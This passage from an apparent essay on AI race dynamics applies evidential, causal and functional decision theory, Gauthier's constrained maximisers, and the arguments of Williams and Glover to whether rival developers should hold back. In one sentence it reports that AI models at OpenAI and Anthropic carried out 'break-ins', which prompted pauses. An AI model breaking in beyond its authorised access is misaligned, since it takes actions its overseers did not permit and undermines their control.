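Causal decision theorists judge an action by what it brings about. Two developers who decide in secret can't affect each other's choices, so on this view each should treat the other's choice as fixed and race. Evidential decision theorists judge an action by how well things are likely to go, given that the person takes it. If two developers think alike, one's decision to hold back is evidence that the other will hold back too, even though it doesn't cause the other to do so.

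Let *q* be the chance that the rival makes the same choice. An evidential reasoner values holding back at 70*q* + 52(1 − *q*) and racing at 64*q* + 76(1 − *q*). Holding back is better when *q* is above 80 per cent. At 90 per cent, holding back is worth 68.2 and racing is worth 65.2.

If the other numbers stay the same, the threshold for a shared loss of *c* is 24/(24 + *c*), which is 89 per cent when *c* is 3 and 55 per cent when *c* is 20. If racing added no danger, even a perfect twin would have no reason to hold back, because racing together would be worth as much as holding back together.

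A record of similar behaviour can easily make *q* seem higher than it is. Two developers that each race 95 per cent of the time, for unrelated reasons, will make the same choice about 90 per cent of the time, but one holding back would be no evidence that the other would too. The relevant measure is how much more likely the rival is to hold back when this developer does than when it races. Even if the rival were certain to race whenever this developer raced, it would have to be at least 67 per cent likely to hold back when this developer did.

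### Hofstadter's twenty friends

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought that rational players should cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) recounts how he tested this idea in 1983 by writing to twenty friends. Each made one choice, without consulting anyone, and that choice applied against all 19 others. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each and two defectors $1 each. If only one cooperated, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator nothing. Everyone would therefore get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected.

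Hofstadter compared the problem to arithmetic, where two schoolchildren on opposite sides of the country will both get 39 if they correctly divide 507 by 13. If reason alone also determines the answer to the dilemma, all rational players will give the same answer, and each would prefer the one that gives everyone $57 to the one that gives everyone $19. He called players superrational if they are rational, expect the others to be rational, and expect the others to share that expectation.

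Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. Some of the cooperators hadn't followed his reasoning. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to record him as a defector. Each player faced 19 others. Five of them (26 per cent) cooperated if the player was a cooperator, and six (32 per cent) if the player was a defector. So cooperating was no sign that the others would cooperate, even though Hofstadter had picked people he considered about equally bright.

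Thinking alike can also lead everyone to race. Hofstadter describes a game in which twenty people each have a button that pays $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. This is a stag hunt for twenty players. A player should hold back if each of the other 19 is at least about 89 per cent likely to do so. But someone who slightly doubts one other player may realise that everybody has the same doubt, which is a much better reason to press. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt", and he suspects that clever players succumb to it sooner.

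### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, try to separate correlations that should affect a decision from those that shouldn't. They think a person should choose as if the choice determines the output of their decision procedure everywhere it is used. Two working calculators give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 because they do the same sum. If both are pink, that is a coincidence, and repainting one won't change the other.

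In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two psychological twins each get $1 million if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A functional decision theorist cooperates because the same reasoning will determine both choices. An evidential decision theorist cooperates because cooperating is evidence that the twin will too.

Evidential and functional decision theory differ when something other than shared reasoning links the choices. Suppose two laboratories often slow down in the same month because their shared supplier runs short of chips. An evidential reasoner might take its own decision to slow down as a sign that the rival is slowing too. A functional decision theorist would ignore the pattern, because its decision doesn't affect the rival's chip supply.

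In the race above, let *k* be the chance that the rival's decision comes from the same reasoning, and *h* the chance that it holds back if its reasoning is different. A functional decision theorist should hold back when

*k* + (1 − *k*)*h*/3 > 2/3.

If a rival who reasons differently would certainly race, *k* has to be above 67 per cent. If that rival would be equally likely to race or hold back, 60 per cent is enough.

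Nobody knows how to measure *k* for two boards of directors. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to work out what would follow if a decision procedure gave a different answer than it does. They also lack a general method for discovering which events depend on the same reasoning. The theory is easy to apply to the twins because the example stipulates that they reason identically.

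### The causal theorist's reply

A causal decision theorist would still race against a twin, because the developer gets 6 or 12 points more by racing, whatever the rival has decided. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, cooperating with a twin is auspicious but not efficacious, meaning that it is a sign of a good result but does not help produce one.

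David Lewis, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), connected this dispute with an older puzzle, Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if she expected you to take it alone, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Causal theorists take both because their choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Lewis argued that another prisoner who is enough like you plays the same part as the predictor. Leslie (1991) thinks Lewis should have drawn a different conclusion from this. Leslie argues that if a perfect double is bound to do whatever you do, acting yourself is as good a way of getting the double to act as causing the double to act would be.

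People who take one box usually end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the puzzle rewards irrationality, while Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards people for what they choose, not how they reason. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 31.2 per cent favoured one, according to *Newcomb's problem*, an online encyclopedia article.

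A developer that isn't sure whether evidential or causal decision theory is right has little reason to hold back in this race. Even with a perfect twin, an evidential reasoner gains only 6 points from restraint (70 rather than 64), while a causal theorist counts a loss of 6 or 12. If the directors gave the two theories equal weight, they would at best be indifferent between restraint and racing.

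### Whether rival laboratories reason alike

AI companies behave alike in some ways, as with the flagship releases and price cuts of November 2026. But they watch each other's products and compete for the same customers, so these similarities don't show that they would independently reach the same decision about a pause.

The summer's pauses are better evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic reacted similarly to similar break-ins by their own models. But those short pauses don't show that either company would give up the lead for everyone's safety if it thought the other would reason the same way.

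Hofstadter's argument also requires the players to be in the same position. A leader and a follower are in different positions, as are a company with $130 billion in the bank and one that needs new investors every few months. The reason for holding back matters too, because a board that pauses because it finds functional decision theory convincing should expect rivals to pause too only if they also find it convincing, and perhaps none do.

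Companies could become more alike if they let AI models set their pace. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that programs are easier to copy and predict than people. Two companies that consulted the same model with the same instructions would make nearly the same decisions. But different instructions could easily make their decisions differ, since a single sentence in the prompt greatly changed how models played in the experiment by Pham and colleagues.

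The argument from similarity also depends on the developer not yet knowing what its rival will do. Once the developer has seen its rival join the race, its own choice is no longer evidence about what the rival will do, so even an evidential reasoner would take 64 over 52.

### Gauthier's readable players

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a player can do better by being disposed to pass up an advantage. A straightforward maximiser, in his terms, always takes the best available option. A constrained maximiser cooperates when it expects the others to cooperate and everyone gains, but doesn't let known defectors exploit it. If players can partly read one another's dispositions, constrained maximisers can cooperate among themselves, whereas a straightforward maximiser finds few partners.

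How well must they read each other? Let *r* be the chance that a rival is a constrained maximiser and *d* the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and both hold back. Let *f* be the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one. Players who don't trust each other race. Compared with racing every time, a constrained maximiser gains 6*rd* − 12(1 − *r*)*f* on average in the race above, and a straightforward one gains 12*rf*. Being constrained is therefore better when

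*rd* > 2*f*.

If half of all rivals are constrained and they recognise each other 80 per cent of the time, the chance of being fooled must be below 20 per cent. If only one in ten is constrained, that chance must be below 4 per cent.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who name Gauthier among their forerunners, use a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show the value of having intentions that others can read. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift to town for $1,000, to be paid on arrival. She can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Travellers who would see no reason to pay once they were safe can't honestly promise to, so the driver will probably leave them behind.

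The standard objection is that becoming someone who pays may be rational, but paying is still a pure loss once the traveller is in town. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same distinction in the puzzle of the two boxes, where a person may have good reason to become disposed to take one box even though taking only one is irrational. Gauthier held that an action is rational if it expresses a disposition that it is rational to have. Critics see no reason why a rational disposition should make every action it produces rational.

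A company can partly avoid this dispute by signing a contract that makes breaking its pledge expensive, since a causal theorist will then keep the pledge too. Without such a contract, rivals have to guess what directors will do under pressure. Outside evaluators can check whether a training run has started, but not whether the board will change its policy next year, as Anthropic's did in February 2026.

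A developer that will hold back whatever happens doesn't benefit from being readable, either. A rival that knows this gets 76 by racing and 70 by holding back, so it races. If the rival knows that the developer will match its choice, it gets 64 by racing and 70 by holding back, so it holds back. Gauthier's argument therefore supports conditional restraint by developers willing to race, but it doesn't support abstaining.

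### Choosing for the sake of something else

Similarity and readability don't help against a rival that is certain to race. Restraint is then rational only if the developer wants something that the usual payoffs leave out.

Suppose a director objects to taking part in a hasty race as strongly as to losing 15 points. Holding back is then her best response to either choice by her rival, as it was under the legal penalty of 15 considered earlier. Her objection doesn't have to be overwhelming, since 15 points is only a quarter of the difference between coming first and coming second.

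The same reasoning applies when refusal could mean poverty or death. Rational choice theory doesn't require people to put their own survival first. A parent who runs into a burning house to save a child may be acting rationally. Someone who would rather die than help cause a catastrophe isn't making a mistake by refusing, as long as refusing serves that goal.

However, she may have confused preventing the catastrophe with having no part in it. Refusing keeps her out of it even if the danger stays the same, but helps prevent it only if refusing makes it less likely. If she thinks she is helping to prevent the catastrophe when she is only staying out of it, she might be throwing her life away by her own standards.

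This kind of argument can also justify too much, because any choice becomes rational if we assume a strong enough preference for it. Before relying on a preference like the director's, we should ask whether she has acted on it before when it meant giving something up, and whether she would still refuse if nobody ever found out.

### George and the keener rival

Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of such a refusal in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, but his health is poor and he can't find work. His wife works to support them, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons.

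George opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples who would probably push the research along faster. The older man is offering George the job partly because this other candidate's zeal alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

A utilitarian, who judges actions by their effect on everyone's happiness, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons would develop more slowly. Careful AI developers reason the same way when they say that someone less careful would replace them if they quit.

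Williams thinks George should refuse. On the utilitarian view, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so other people's plans can determine what George must do. His supposed duty to build weapons would be weaker if nobody keener wanted the job, and stronger the more dangerous the other candidate was. By the same reasoning, the most reckless AI company would give every careful person the strongest reason to join the race.

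Williams objects that George may have built his life partly around his opposition to these weapons. If so, he can't treat it as one source of satisfaction among many and give it up whenever someone else's ambitions change the totals. Williams thinks that demanding this of George attacks his integrity. Williams would therefore have disliked the calculation in which the director's objection was worth 15 points. It correctly predicts when she will refuse, but it treats her conviction as something she would trade for a large enough gain.

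Williams doesn't say people should always keep out of evil. In his other example, a soldier is about to shoot twenty captives, and a visitor, Jim, can save nineteen by killing one himself. The captives beg him to do it. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should kill the one, but not obviously right. Marshall (2025), in a thesis on the integrity objection, takes Williams to mean that someone in Jim's position could have misgivings about the killing without being irrational.

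An AI developer's position can resemble either case. Jim knows exactly whom he will save, and they want him to act, while George can only hope to slow some research by an unknown amount. A developer that joins the race to keep out a worse one usually has George's kind of evidence, although it may claim Jim's kind of justification. It is also less innocent than George, since its own system might cause the disaster.

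### Glover on making no difference

In "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examines the excuse George could give for taking the job. He remarks that most people are unlikely to take this excuse very seriously in some of its uses, but that it is hard to refute, especially for those who judge actions mainly by their consequences. He separates "if I don't do it, someone else will" from other arguments that one person's act is insignificant.

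Some of those arguments treat a contribution as negligible only because the whole problem is enormous. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, calls this a size illusion. With 8.2 billion people alive, a developer whose exit cuts the risk of extinction by a third of a percentage point would prevent about 27 million deaths on average, though the developer might think such a small reduction hardly worth the trouble.

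Other contributions are too small for anyone to notice. Glover imagines a hundred bandits robbing a hundred villagers, each of whom has a hundred baked beans for lunch. If each bandit takes one villager's lunch, he clearly harms that villager. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager, nobody can detect the difference any one bandit makes, but the villagers still go hungry. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total harm. Similarly, a developer can't call its share of a danger zero just because nobody can measure it.

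Some harms happen only once contributions pass a definite threshold, much as one vote can decide an election. A single contribution usually has no effect but occasionally determines whether the harm happens, so its importance depends on the chance that it will be decisive. One developer's exit, for example, might not affect the leader's safety testing unless that developer was the competitor the leader feared most.

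None of this defeats the argument from replacement. If a rival would create exactly the same danger in the developer's place, the developer's exit does not reduce that danger even slightly. Glover's principles help only when the contribution is small and no one else would make it anyway.

Another objection doesn't depend on consequences. The earlier course notes, Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), point out that Glover assumes an action matters only if it makes a difference to others. People who care about fairness think unfairness is bad even when it leaves nobody worse off. A company that raced while benefiting from its competitors' restraint would be treating them unfairly, however little danger it added.

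### Clean hands at other people's expense

Someone who refuses may be keeping their own conscience clear while others suffer the consequences. Suppose a careful developer's exit would raise the risk of extinction from 14 to 15 per cent, as in the earlier example of five developers whose behaviour doesn't change. That extra percentage point amounts to 82 million expected deaths. Williams discusses the accusation that refusing in such a case is a "kind of self-indulgent squeamishness".

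He replies that the accusation assumes what it is supposed to prove, because it treats the person's reluctance as merely an unpleasant feeling, which weighs little against many lives. But to that person, the reluctance expresses a judgement that the act is wrong, and calling it squeamish doesn't show that the judgement is mistaken. This is a good answer to the insult, but the 82 million deaths still have to be weighed, and Williams's own verdict on Jim suggests that enough lives can outweigh a refusal.

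A better defence in many AI cases is that nobody knows whether the exit would lead to more deaths or fewer, since it might ease the pressure on the other developers. A critic who accuses a developer of putting its own clear conscience ahead of other people's welfare needs some evidence that the exit would leave them worse off.

The refusal might also influence other people. Williams doubts that George's example would change anyone's behaviour because George has no public role, but the head of a leading AI company does. Glover argued that independent moral acts make it easier for others to resist social pressure. Neither effect is large enough to take for granted, and the pauses of 2026 provide little evidence for either.

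Another weakness of the argument from replacement is that every competitor can use it. Each of five companies can believe that it is the most careful and must stay in the race to keep out someone worse. At most one of them can be right about being the most careful, yet all five keep racing. A company should therefore have evidence of its safety beyond its own opinion before it accuses those who leave of squeamishness.

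### Who may impose the loss

George's refusal would also hurt his children, who would go on suffering from the family's lack of money and are too young to agree to that. A person's right to sacrifice himself has limits when others depend on him. But an engineer who resigns from an AI company mostly gives up her own salary and career, and she doesn't need anyone's permission to do that.

A chief executive who closes the company also gives up other people's salaries and savings. She may resign as a matter of conscience, but she can't treat her own objection to racing as if all the staff and shareholders shared it. Her authority to impose the loss depends on what they agreed to. OpenAI warned in its 2018 charter that it might one day stop competing, and Anthropic disclosed its training pauses before selling shares to the public. Investors who bought with that knowledge have less reason to complain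 about a short pause, but neither company told them to expect a permanent exit.

Williams points out that George's wife has some reason to care about his integrity, whereas the captives have no reason to care about Jim's. Employees who joined a company because of its mission may similarly want the company to keep its word, even at some cost to themselves, though others may have joined for the money. A company can reduce the conflict by setting aside enough cash to support its staff while they look for other work. A rich company that plans its exit can afford this more easily than one close to bankruptcy.

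A head of government has the least freedom to act on private conscience. Unlike shareholders or employees, citizens who disagree can't sell their shares or look for another employer, and some are too young to vote or not yet born. Ukraine's parliament declared its intention to give up nuclear weapons in 1990, which gave its leaders some mandate, but some of the soldiers who have fought Russia since 2022 weren't alive at the time.

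A leader who thinks abstaining is right therefore needs to persuade the public or its representatives, and to weigh conquest against catastrophe as the citizens would. If they disagree with her, she can resign rather than carry out a policy she considers monstrous.

Racing needs a mandate as well, because it exposes a government's citizens to a possible catastrophe that they may never have agreed to risk, along with people in other countries who had no vote. Both racing and refusing impose danger on others, so the lack of explicit consent doesn't by itself favour either policy.
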